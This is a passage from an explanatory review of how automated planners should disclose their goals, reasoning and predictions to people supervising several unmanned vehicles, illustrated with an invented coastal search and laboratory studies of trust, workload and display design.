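# What automation should reveal about itself to operators of several unmanned vehicles

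## One operator, several vehicles and a fallible planner

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no crew aboard. Armed forces use them for reconnaissance and supply, and civilians use them for search and rescue and farming. Many can now steer themselves, so one operator can supervise several at once, usually with the help of a planner, which is software that recommends which vehicle should do which job. The planner is often right but sometimes wrong, and the operator can accept, change or reject its recommendations.

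Suppose a walker has gone missing on a stretch of coast, and a small aircraft, a ground vehicle and a boat are available to search. The planner estimates that the aircraft would take 12 minutes to get there, the boat 15 and the ground vehicle 25, and it recommends the aircraft. But the planner has not accounted for a squall on the aircraft's route that will add six minutes, so the boat would get there first. The operator has half a minute to accept the recommendation or override it, while also watching other vehicles.

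That example is invented, but much of the evidence on how people use a planner's advice comes from very similar laboratory missions. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave 88 undergraduates 150 missions each, with two vehicles to choose from and at most 30 seconds per choice. Each vehicle had three scores: time to the search area, fuel needed, and how easily outsiders could spot it. On-screen percentages set how much each score counted. The choice took more work with weights of 40, 40 and 20 than with 80, 10 and 10, when the student could nearly ignore all but one score. The planner was right on 80% of missions. On the rest it had left out something relevant, such as rain on a vehicle's route, or miscalculated its effect. The researchers also planted small errors in a tenth of the missions where the advice was correct, so a student who spotted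 a mistake still had to work out whether it changed the answer.

Other groups have used the same arrangement. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes six studies in which people responded to an automated system's proposals, including experiments on defending a base with land, air and sea vehicles.

### Supervising instead of piloting

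Someone who pilots a single vehicle by remote control sees where it is heading, moves a stick, sees the effect and corrects. In supervisory control, a computer takes over this cycle. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition in which the operator sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then and receives information, while the computer reads the sensors, moves the controls and reads the sensors again. Its broader definition also includes a computer that condenses data for the operator, or turns a general command into detailed actions, without acting on feedback of its own. In the coastal search, the boat's autopilot fits the strict definition because it holds the course by itself, while the planner fits the broader one because it condenses information into advice.

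The supervisor repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning. On the coast, the operator chooses the boat, sends it, watches its progress, takes over if it gets caught in a net, and perhaps concludes that the planner's estimates are too optimistic in bad weather. The operator makes small adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring, but applies lessons to planning only over long ones. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous", and as depending more on thinking than on hand and eye.

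The laboratory missions cover only the start of this cycle. The student picks a vehicle, learns at once whether the choice was right and moves on without having to monitor the vehicle's journey. The feedback is also more complete than in a real search, where an operator who sends the boat does not learn how the aircraft would have fared.

An operator who no longer steers the aircraft still has to supervise them. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* describes an experiment in which participants monitored the health of several unmanned aircraft, analysed sensor data and reassigned aircraft as the mission changed. They found this harder with more than six aircraft than with three, and much of the added difficulty came from interactions between the aircraft. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, warns that such demands can cause operators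 to lose track of the situation or rely too heavily on the automation, and that their own skills may fade.

### The vehicles and the planner

The operator must understand both the vehicles and the planner that assigns them, and either can fail while the other works properly. Sheridan and Hennessy make the same distinction in their account of control levels. One computer interacts with the supervisor, other computers below it run particular tasks, and a single supervisor and computer may serve many of these lower systems.

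The operator needs to know where each vehicle is, what it is doing and what it can do under present conditions. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a vehicle that is unreliable in certain terrain but communicates well with the command centre and marks threats accurately. The operator also needs to know which factors went into the planner's recommendation, how much each one counted, and what the planner may have left out. A recommendation to send the aircraft could be poor because the planner did not account for the squall. It could also be poor because the planner reasoned soundly from wrong information, as it would if the aircraft's camera had iced over and no sensor had reported the fault.

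In the student experiments, only the planner made mistakes. The vehicle scores on the map and the weather notices were accurate, so a careful student could always work out the right answer from them. The experiments therefore tested how well people judge a planner when they have no reason to doubt the vehicles, whereas an operator in the field may have to doubt both.

People can, at least in principle, trust a vehicle and the planner separately. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it, so an operator might lose faith in the boat and keep faith in the planner. Losing faith in the planner but not the boat is more troublesome, because every vehicle's assignment passes through the planner. The planner may also be several programs. *Human-Agent Teaming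 For Effective Multirobot Management* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2016) discusses two arrangements. In one of them, separate software agents for managing the vehicles, planning and monitoring the mission sit between one operator and a mixed set of vehicles.

A mixed team of vehicles is harder to supervise than a team of identical ones. What an operator learns about one of three identical aircraft applies to the other two, but an aircraft, a ground vehicle and a boat differ in speed, endurance and what their sensors can detect. They also fail for different reasons. Wind that drains the aircraft's battery may hardly affect the ground vehicle, while a washed-out track would stop the ground vehicle.

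The vehicles also need attention at different intervals. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) simulated one operator with three vehicles and gave each vehicle a neglect time, which is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They assumed 60 seconds for an aircraft taking pictures, 30 for a surface vessel on the same task, because others might detect it more easily, and 120 for an aircraft relaying communications. So two aircraft of the same type can need attention at different intervals if their tasks differ. The simulation also added time whenever the operator switched between unlike vehicles or tasks, to represent mental readjustment. When several vehicles needed help at once, the operator could take them in order of arrival or by priority, a choice that hardly arises when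 all the vehicles and tasks are the same.

Mixed teams did not always do worse in this simulation. Performance fell as the operator grew busier (correlation about −0.9), and under some strategies a mixed team that left the operator less busy could do better than a uniform one. The model had no human participants and treated the difficulty of understanding unlike vehicles only as lost time, so it did not cover an operator who responds promptly but misjudges what the boat can do.

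### Accepting and rejecting advice

A recommendation is correct or incorrect, and the operator accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Chen and colleagues name these outcomes with terms from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from its absence. Here, the signal is a correct recommendation.

| Recommendation | Operator's decision | Outcome | Use of the automation | Trust it suggests |
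|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Hit | Proper use | Calibrated trust |
| Correct | Rejects | Miss | Disuse | Distrust |
| Incorrect | Accepts | False alarm | Misuse | Overtrust |
| Incorrect | Rejects | Correct rejection | Proper disuse | Calibrated trust |

A "false alarm" here means that the operator treated bad advice as good. The name is awkward because no alarm need sound, and this literature also uses the phrase in its everyday sense. Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper is the usual source for the terms misuse and disuse, define misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as neglect or underuse of it. They trace much disuse to warnings that go off when nothing is wrong. For a planner that gives one recommendation at a time, misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

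Chen and colleagues add a fifth case, in which the operator rightly rejects the advice but then makes a wrong choice. This can happen only with three or more vehicles. For example, the operator on the coast might recognize that the aircraft is the wrong recommendation but then send the ground vehicle, which is also wrong.

An operator's overall score can hide how well the operator catches the planner's errors. If a planner is right on 80 of 100 missions, an operator who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions and stops none of the 20 errors. Another operator who accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 14 of the 20 incorrect ones makes 86 correct decisions. The totals are close, but the first operator adds nothing to the planner. Researchers therefore report the hit rate, which is the share of correct recommendations accepted (100% and 90% here), and the correct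 rejection rate, which is the share of incorrect ones rejected (0% and 70%). From these they calculate d', which measures how well the operator tells good advice from bad, and c, which measures any general tendency to agree.

Accepting every recommendation can leave people worse off than having no planner. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 undergraduates a similar task with a 25-second limit and a planner that was right 75% of the time. In practice missions without the planner, the students chose correctly 82 to 84% of the time. A planner that is less accurate than its user can still help if the user can tell when it is right.

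The last column of the table needs more caution than the others. Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, which for these decisions means how well it performs in the case at hand, including any squall. Accepting advice is a behaviour, and a single acceptance cannot show that the operator's trust is calibrated. An operator who accepts everything is counted as "calibrated" on 80 missions out of 100 without ever having matched their trust to the automation's performance.

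### How experiments measure the results

Experimenters measure performance by counting the four outcomes and timing the decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues timed only correct decisions, and in the 2024 experiment they counted a missed deadline as an error.

Researchers usually measure workload by asking participants to rate it. On the NASA Task Load Index, participants score six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. They then compare the scales in 15 pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Participants normally complete the index after a block of missions. The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique is quicker, since they give a single number from 1 to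 10 after each mission. In their first 2025 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues mixed two kinds of display within one block and used the NASA index at the end, so they could not tell from the ratings which display had created more work. For the second experiment, they switched to a rating after every mission.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique tests it by freezing the simulation without warning and asking questions with definite answers, such as which vehicle has the least fuel. The Situation Present Assessment Method asks the questions while the work continues, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains. The freezing method has the better-documented record. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews, cites an analysis of 152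 studies in which it detected an expected difference 85.5% of the time, rising to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as its designers intended. Yet of the five early experiments on transparency that Bhaskara reviewed, only one measured situation awareness. When a study doesn't measure it, readers have to infer from people's decisions whether they understood what was happening.

Trust ratings come from questionnaires with items such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". Researchers can also infer trust from behaviour, such as how often people comply, how quickly they respond and how often they step in. The two approaches often give different results. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that it was "quite low" on average.

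This is one reason not to count a rise in rated trust as a success. A more basic reason is that a display that exposes a planner's weaknesses should lower trust in it. Transparency is how well an interface lets the operator understand the automation's intent, reasons, predictions and limits, and Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to increase with it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They also cite a study in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly once the advice included detailed pictures.

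The 2024 student experiment shows that trust ratings can rise with almost no improvement in how often people reject bad recommendations. One display showed the weight that the planner gave to each score. A fuller one added bar graphs of how the planner had arrived at the scores, including the weather it had taken into account. With the fuller display, average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale and the hit rate rose from 86% to 91%, but the correct rejection rate rose only from 72% to 73%. Students made better decisions overall, so the added trust was partly justified. But the planner gave 25 bad recommendations in each block of 100 missions, and students accepted about seven of them with either display.

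The fuller display also gave the students more to read. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to add to workload unless the display took over some of the operator's calculations. The students rated their workload slightly lower and made correct decisions about a second sooner, so the bar graphs may well have saved them some arithmetic. But they had only one mission and nothing else to do. Lee and See describe studies in which people whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures, while people with several tasks and highly reliable automation, like the operator on the coast, tended to trust it too much and miss its failures.

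Sheridan and Hennessy's rule was to give such an operator all the information that suits a particular decision, "but no more". The rule is hard to apply. There is a case for showing the planner's goal, its reasons, its forecast for each vehicle, the limits of its competence and its confidence in the current recommendation. Which of these should the planner disclose, when an already busy operator has to read everything it shows?

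## What automation transparency means

What automation should reveal depends partly on what transparency means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways. Chen and colleagues treat it as a "descriptive quality of an interface", which is how well the interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. An agent is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence, so the planner counts as one. Bhaskara uses the word for the operator's awareness of the agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention. Lyons and Havig use it for a relation between the operator and the agent, which need shared awareness and shared intent to work well together.

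In the coastal search, the screen might display a note that the planner's estimate leaves out the squall, but in a corner where the operator never looks. The interface would be somewhat transparent in Chen and colleagues' sense but not at all in Bhaskara's, because the operator remains unaware of the omission. Someone who thinks of transparency as a relation might add that the planner should detect that nobody has read the note.

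The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research on people who work with AI, defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system" and then adds Chen and colleagues' wording. Understandability depends on the user as well as the system. A display that a trained crew reads at a glance may mean little to a student who has just started an experiment.

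If transparency is defined as a property of the display, researchers can test whether it improves operators' awareness by changing the display and measuring what operators understand. Defining transparency as the operator's awareness would make that improvement true by definition. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) uses the transparency level to describe what the agent communicates, and treats the operator's situation awareness as something separate that the communication should support.

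The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, also has a definition that engineers can test. Its P7001 standard describes transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) quotes the standard as requiring this information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and meaningful to the person who receives it. The other definitions do not mention honesty, although a display could easily give a plausible reason that played no part in the recommendation.

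Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish seeing into automation from seeing through it. An operator who sees into a planner can observe its goals and workings. An operator who sees through a remote-control link forgets it is there and feels in direct touch with the task. Some branches of engineering use "transparent" in this second sense, which is almost the reverse of the first. Boeing took the see-through approach with software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reported too steep a climb. The flight crew's manual did not mention the software. When faulty sensors triggered it on two flights, the pilots fought a system they could not see, and both aircraft crashed. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call the first kind of transparency "apparency", a word that Sheridan and Verplank introduced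 in 1978, but the term has not caught on.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, built their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from three older ideas. The most visible is Endsley's 1995 theory, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Bhaskara illustrates it with a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, infers their goal from their position, and estimates how likely they are to attack. The SAT model has three matching levels, but they describe what an interface should tell the operator about the agent.

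| SAT level | What the operator learns | Example from the coastal search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Goal: reach the walker. Proposal: send the aircraft |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Arrival time counts most, and the aircraft is fastest |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty | Arrival in 12 minutes, or later if the weather turns |

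Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, in which Chen and colleagues include resource limits, risks, trade-offs between alternatives, constraints and affordances (features of the surroundings that help the agent). They describe a display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot. One kind of icon warns of hazards, such as rough ground that may overheat the robot, and a green eye marks a place where nothing blocks its view. Level 2 information can also include what the agent does not know. For example, a blue icon with a phone mast means that the robot needs more information about signal strength.

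The belief-desire-intention account of agents, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995, distinguishes three kinds of information that automation can disclose. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it should achieve, and intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing. These technical terms describe parts of a program and need not imply a mind. The agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. The planner on the coast has the goal of reaching the walker soon, the intention of using the aircraft, and a stored belief that the aircraft's route is clear. Only the belief is wrong, so if the screen showed just the goal and the intention, the operator would have no reason to object.

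Goals and intentions belong to level 1, but the model does not assign beliefs to a single level. In Chen and colleagues' design for a multi-vehicle planner, weather reports appear at level 1, partly so that operators can check the factors behind a plan against known conditions. The limits the weather places on the plan appear at level 2.

The third idea behind the model is Lee and See's set of bases for trust: purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the automation to do, process is whether its algorithms suit the task, and performance is how reliable, predictable and capable it is. All three appear at SAT level 1, where the current goal counts as purpose, planning and progress count as process, and current results count as performance. Chen and colleagues also list past performance at both levels 2 and 3.

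Endsley's levels build on one another. Chen and colleagues remark that transparency may not be cumulative, because the SAT levels "are simply different aspects" of it. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3). *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which revises the model, describes the levels as independent but draws loops between them, because a change of plan alters both the constraints that matter and the outcomes to expect. Both descriptions can be right, because the operator may need only some of the planner's goals, reasons and predictions even though these depend on one another. The early experiments that Bhaskara reviewed typically added each level to the ones below it, so they could not show whether levels 1 and 3 would be enough on their own.

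Skraaning and colleagues are harsher, finding the model's foundations weak and its levels ambiguous. They point out that interfaces built on the model place the same kind of content at different levels, even when those interfaces come from the laboratory that devised it.

### Lyons's models

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) sorts the information by topic instead of by level. Earlier studies had mostly limited transparency to explaining odd behaviour, reporting reliability, or describing how a system analyses data. Lyons wanted something more comprehensive and proposed four "models" that a robot should convey to its user.

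The intentional model covers what the designers built the robot to do and the general rules it follows, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers the steps of the current task and the robot's current goal, progress, errors, and capabilities in this setting. The analytical model covers how the robot makes decisions, and the environment model covers what it has detected about terrain, weather, threats, and time pressure.

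Even general knowledge of how a robot works can help an operator catch a particular error. Lyons imagines a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this, and who learns that the ground sensors are compromised, can take more control of the navigation even if the robot hasn't detected a fault.

Lyons expects training to convey much of this, especially the intentional and analytical models, and considers displays better suited to what changes during a mission. An operator could therefore understand a planner well even with a sparse screen. Chen and colleagues define transparency only in terms of the interface, so by their definition that screen would not be very transparent.

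Lyons also describes a second kind of transparency, in which the machine shows the information it has about the human. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how much autonomy the machine currently has. A human state model covers the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue, so the machine could recommend taking on more of the work when it detects overload. This is demanding because the machine must first measure the operator's state. But if the planner's screen shows that it has marked a busy operator as free, the operator can at least correct it.

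The 2018 revision of the SAT model adopts this idea of teamwork and adds information that flows from the operator to the agent. For example, if a planner shows that it considered three constraints, an operator who has read an intelligence report may know that one no longer matters and tell the planner to ignore it. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, likewise want people and artificial agents to understand one another's capabilities, limits, inputs and outputs. Transparency in this sense is a relation between people and agents, and improving the screen is only part of achieving it.

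The frameworks put information about capability and its limits in several different categories. In the SAT model, a vehicle's remaining fuel belongs to level 1, its range and sensors to level 2, and the automation's reliability and likelihood of error to level 3. Lyons puts capability in the task model, with the example of sensors that are worse at detecting signs of life in mountains. Limits that arise from the surroundings go in the environment model, with the example of a robot whose sensors work less well after hostile activity forces it to fly higher. This example is hard to distinguish from the one about mountains.

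The National Academies treat a system's limits and the ways it might err as part of understandability, and its ability to perform in upcoming situations as part of predictability. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), who work on drone teams for emergencies, limit transparency to observing the machine's progress and predicting its plans. They place knowledge of its capabilities and signs of its trustworthiness under coordination. A designer could meet most of the requirements on any of these lists without telling the operator plainly what a vehicle cannot do.

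### Where one sentence about fog belongs

A single statement can fit more than one SAT level. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which the fullest display included the statement "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The experimenters reasonably counted this as projected uncertainty, which is level 3, because it concerns a future speed. But fog is also a current condition and limits what the vehicles can do, and Chen and colleagues list weather reports at level 1 and environmental constraints at level 2.

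In a rival model from *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), also based on Endsley's theory, the sentence about the effect of fog on speed could belong to level 2 or level 3. The model's example of level 2, the possible effect of weather on whether an unmanned aircraft is available, is very similar. But its level 3 contains predictions about future events and their uncertainties, which fits the sentence just as well.

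Lyons's models are no easier to apply. The environment model covers the fog, and the task model covers how fast the vehicle can go in it. If the sentence means that the planner has no way to calculate speed in fog, it describes the planner's method and belongs in the analytical model.

Wright and colleagues, in experiments that Bhaskara also reviews, classified fog differently. Their agent recommended a new route for a convoy and gave "Dense Fog" as the reason, so they counted fog as reasoning. A fuller display added that the report was an hour old, which they also counted as reasoning. Yet Chen and colleagues use an outdated weather report as an example of a level 3 limitation. A finding about "level 3 information" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the display said.

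Whatever its level, the sentence gives the operator little to act on. The operator cannot tell from it whether the planner ignored the fog or allowed for it. In a later experiment, Stowers and colleagues had the agent also state its assumption, for example that it did not know how long a search would take and was assuming the searchers would find the man quickly. The operator also cannot tell whether the fog could change the decision. On the coast, the boat needs 15 minutes and the aircraft, with the squall, needs 18. If the fog slows only the boat, it must cut the boat's speed by more than a sixth to make the aircraft faster. The National Academies distinguish uncertainty about a projection, such as the boat's speed, from uncertainty about whether a decision will bring the desired result. How either relates to the planner's confidence in its recommendation is a separate question.

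### Explanations, status displays and ecological interfaces

The National Academies divide system transparency into two parts. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability lets the operator learn afterward the logic behind an action or recommendation. The Academies expect people to decide mainly from the display in fast operations. They expect explanations to improve people's mental models, or their understanding of how the system works, for later missions.

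Timing separates the two better than content does. Planning software can give the reasons for its recommendation before the operator decides. Those reasons explain a choice the software has already made, but they can still inform the operator's decision. If the operator instead reads them at a debriefing the next day, they can only help with the next search.

A plain status display shows a vehicle's position, speed and remaining fuel. SAT level 1 includes much of this, but also requires the agent's goals and intentions. Lyons gives the example of a search robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault to one who believes that it is returning to base. The status display would show the same position and speed in both cases.

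Ecological interface design starts from the task instead of the machine's reasoning. The designer identifies the constraints on the work, such as fuel, distance and time, and draws them so that the operator can see how they relate without calculating. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell for a map of several unmanned vehicles. The vehicles that can reach the target soonest have the largest icons, and the opacity of each icon shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. A large but faint icon would mark a vehicle that could arrive quickly but lacks the right equipment. For fuel, a grid of blocks represents a full tank, and coloured blocks represent the fuel each plan will use. If a new plan extends the coloured blocks past a red line, the vehicle would have to refuel.

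The difference between an ecological display and a display of the planner's reasoning matters most when the planner has overlooked something. If the planner has no record of a squall, its list of reasons will not include the squall, and the operator has to notice that it is missing. An ecological display that takes its weather from a separate source would show the squall across the aircraft's route even if the planner had not considered it. But a display of the task alone would not show, for example, that the planner weighted arrival time twice as heavily as fuel.

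Designers can combine SAT with ecological design, which Chen and colleagues treat as one way to supply SAT information. They cite studies that used ecological design to show an agent's capabilities and limitations, and report that it consistently helped operators understand and predict the agent's behaviour.

### The argument for transparency

Advocates of transparency seldom set out their argument in full. It needs four premises:

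1. Without a transparent display, operators cannot spot the planner's errors.
2. The display contains the evidence that would reveal an error.
3. Operators read that evidence.
4. Reading it changes their decisions for the better.

Operators often have other ways to spot an error, as the students in the laboratory missions did. They may see the squall on a weather map, hear about it by radio, or know the coast. Some automation also works well enough that nobody needs to see how it works. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars, which silently compensates when the tyres lose grip and saves thousands of lives a year. A transparent display is most clearly needed when a planner processes more information than a person could review in the time available, but then the operator may not have time to check the reasons for the plan either.

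The display may also not show the evidence an operator needs to find the automation's errors. The National Academies warn that an AI system may lack the self-awareness to recognize when it is near the limits of what it can do. A planner that never received the squall report cannot list the squall as a source of uncertainty. Software that has learned from data may have no reasoning that a person could follow. An operator can still sometimes find an error that the automation does not report. In Lyons's example of the compromised ground sensors, a description of the robot's sources was enough. But the operator must already know what the description should include and notice what is missing.

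Operators watching several vehicles have limited attention, and researchers disagree about whether automation should explain itself to them in real time. According to the National Academies, some argue that systems which learn will make real-time transparency more necessary, because operators' mental models will go out of date. Others think that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as they work, so they should learn what they need in training and briefings beforehand, or in debriefings afterwards. Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical attempt to let operators see into advanced automation would almost certainly overload them. These objections are more to how much a display shows, and when, than to transparency itself, since an operator with half a minute to decide could still read one well-chosen line.

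Reading the evidence behind a recommendation can make an operator's decision worse. The National Academies cite research in which explanations raised the risk of over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. An operator might accept a bad recommendation just because it came with reasons. People also misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds increase about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. Wording matters too, since people take more risks when a display describes the same choice in terms of losses rather than success.

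A display stops an error only if all four premises hold for that error. Suppose the operator has no other way to spot the planner's mistakes. The display contains the evidence for 80% of the bad recommendations, the operator reads it in 80% of those cases, and then rejects the recommendation in 80% of the cases where they read it. The display then stops only about 51% of the errors. Adding detail might make the display more likely to contain the evidence, but it also gives the operator more to read. The argument is probably strongest for showing the planner's intent, because the software already has its goal on record and the display can state it in a few words.

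## Showing intent

The intent of a vehicle or planner consists of its goal, its plan for reaching that goal, and its next action. In the coastal search, the goal is to reach the walker, the plan is to fly the aircraft round the headland and along the beach, and the next action is to take off. The operator may need to know all three, since an action on its own can be as puzzling as the hovering of Lyons's search robot. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* similarly divides intent into long-term goals, short sequences of actions and immediate actions, and advises designers not to mix them in a single signal.

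A planner's intent can change from mission to mission, while the purpose it was designed for stays the same. A planner built for coastal rescue, for example, has a different intent when the operator asks it to find a dinghy instead of a walker. Intent also differs from prediction. If a squall delays an aircraft sent to find a walker by six minutes, the predicted arrival time was wrong, but the display of intent was right because the aircraft did set out for the walker along the planned route. Operators check whether the intent matches what they want, and use what they know about the world to check predictions.

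Some frameworks do not separate what a machine plans to do from what it predicts will happen. Cleland-Huang and colleagues put a machine's future intentions and its future states in the same category, and *Designing Intent Communication* groups planned actions with predicted outcomes. The SAT model separates them, with proposed actions at level 1 and predictions at level 3.

### Routes on a map

A common way to show a vehicle's plan is to draw its route on a map. Chen and colleagues describe FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface in which a proposed route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid when the operator confirms it. If proposed and confirmed routes looked the same, a busy operator could think a vehicle was on its way when it was still waiting for approval.

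Intent matters most when the operator loses contact with a vehicle. Chen and colleagues recommend marking on the map where and when the link failed, where the vehicle was going, where its instructions send it when it loses contact, and where it will go once contact returns. Without a live position, the stored plan is the operator's best guide to where the vehicle is. But a crashed vehicle would look the same on this map as one following its instructions.

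### Plays and the IMPACT control station

A route shows where a vehicle is going but not what it is meant to achieve there. One solution is for the operator to state the goal by calling a play, a named team manoeuvre, as a coach might in American football. The software then fills in the details. The idea comes from Playbook, a system that lets operators call ready-made but adjustable manoeuvres with short commands.

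The Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (IMPACT) is a prototype control station built around plays. One operator uses it to direct air, ground and surface vehicles that defend a simulated military base. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes what happens when the operator calls for air surveillance of a building. A software agent recommends a vehicle based on its travel time, fuel and other factors, and a second program plans a route that avoids no-fly zones. Once the play is running, a third program monitors it and alerts the operator if, for example, the vehicle will be late.

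The station does not have to explain the goal of a play that the operator chose, but it does have to show how the software filled in the rest, since the agent may have picked an aircraft that the operator was saving for another job. Chen and colleagues therefore want the station to show each play's goal, each vehicle's role and its basic route. On the IMPACT map, a play's vehicles and routes share one colour, with dashed lines for plays in preparation and solid lines for those under way.

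A single event at the base may call for several plays, so the operator also has a task list. The most urgent tasks are in the top row, and clicking on a task opens a window with the message that prompted it, its subtasks and which of them are complete. Frost and colleagues asked 24 participants to rate the list after using it with a human or automated teammate. On a five-point scale, participants gave it 4.46 for putting tasks in the right order and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. But they disliked having to open a window to check progress, and wanted it to be easier to see which plays belonged to which task. The redesigned list has a progress bar under each task, with one section per subtask, and shows a task and its plays in the same colour. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the new version, and the ratings of the old one don't measure whether it improved participants' decisions.

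In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report that evaluations of the whole station supported having one operator use it to manage a dozen simulated vehicles. The station combines plays with new planning software and displays, so the result is weak evidence about the value of showing intent by itself.

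### Intent of a group

A station controlling a dozen vehicles can show intent for each vehicle, each group or the whole mission. An operator who checks only the individual vehicles can miss that the group is pursuing the wrong goal, because each route can look sensible on its own.

Suppose the coast has 12 square kilometres of open beach and water and a rocky cove of one square kilometre. A witness saw someone near the cove, so the operator puts the chance that the walker is there at 60%, with the other 40% spread evenly over the open coast. The cove is slow to search, so in the hour before dark the three vehicles can cover either the whole open coast or the cove and eight square kilometres of open coast. The planner's goal is to search the largest possible area, so it leaves out the cove.

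The aircraft flies up and down the long beach, the boat sweeps the bay, and the ground vehicle follows the coast path. Each route suits its vehicle, stays clear of rocks and leaves enough fuel to return, and no two routes overlap. But if the vehicles always find the walker when they search the right place, this plan has a 40% chance of success, compared with about 87% for the plan that includes the cove (60% plus two-thirds of 40%). The plan contains no factual mistakes about the coast. An operator who inspects the routes one at a time may well approve them all, but would see the problem if the display included the line "Goal: search the largest area before dark".

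A mission display would be useful if several groups were searching. It could show, for example, that two of them intend to search the same bay and none intends to search the next one.

In a large swarm, the intent of the group may not exist in any single vehicle. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) studied operators who supervised four groups of 200 simulated aircraft. Each group had to find the most valuable target within range and move to it. Individual aircraft came to favour a target as they inspected it or met others that favoured it. Once 30% of a group favoured the same target, the group's aircraft began to commit to that target, and at 50% the group moved. The operator could add support for a target, tell a group to abandon one, or order the move early once support had reached 30%.

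One display showed all 800 aircraft as moving symbols, coloured according to whether they were undecided, favoured a target or had committed to one. The other showed a single icon for each group, with four sections that grew brighter as more aircraft entered each state, and shaded each target according to its support. Operators who saw the group icons reached the best target in 88% of decisions, compared with 75% for those who saw every aircraft, and were slightly faster. In simulations without an operator, the groups found the best target about 74% of the time, so operators who saw every aircraft did only slightly better than no operator.

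This is good evidence that a group display can work, but the two groups of 28 users came from different universities, so differences between the users may explain some of the gap. The average value of the chosen targets also did not differ significantly between the displays, which suggests that many of the wrong choices were nearly as good as the right one.

A group display can also hide vehicles that depart from the group's intent. In some trials, a few aircraft lost touch with their group and kept exploring a target that the operator had told the group to abandon. The display still showed some support for the target, and Roundtree and colleagues suspect that this led operators to repeat the command. They suggest showing zero support as soon as the operator abandons a target. That would represent the group's intent correctly but hide the aircraft still exploring the target, which could matter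 a great deal if the operator abandoned it because it was dangerous.

### Several operators sharing a team

When several people direct the same vehicles, they also need to know one another's intent. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 university students worked in pairs, and each pair shared nine small laboratory robots. The pairs had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area, for up to eight points. If both partners commanded the same robot, it followed the later command, so one student could undo the other's work without knowing it.

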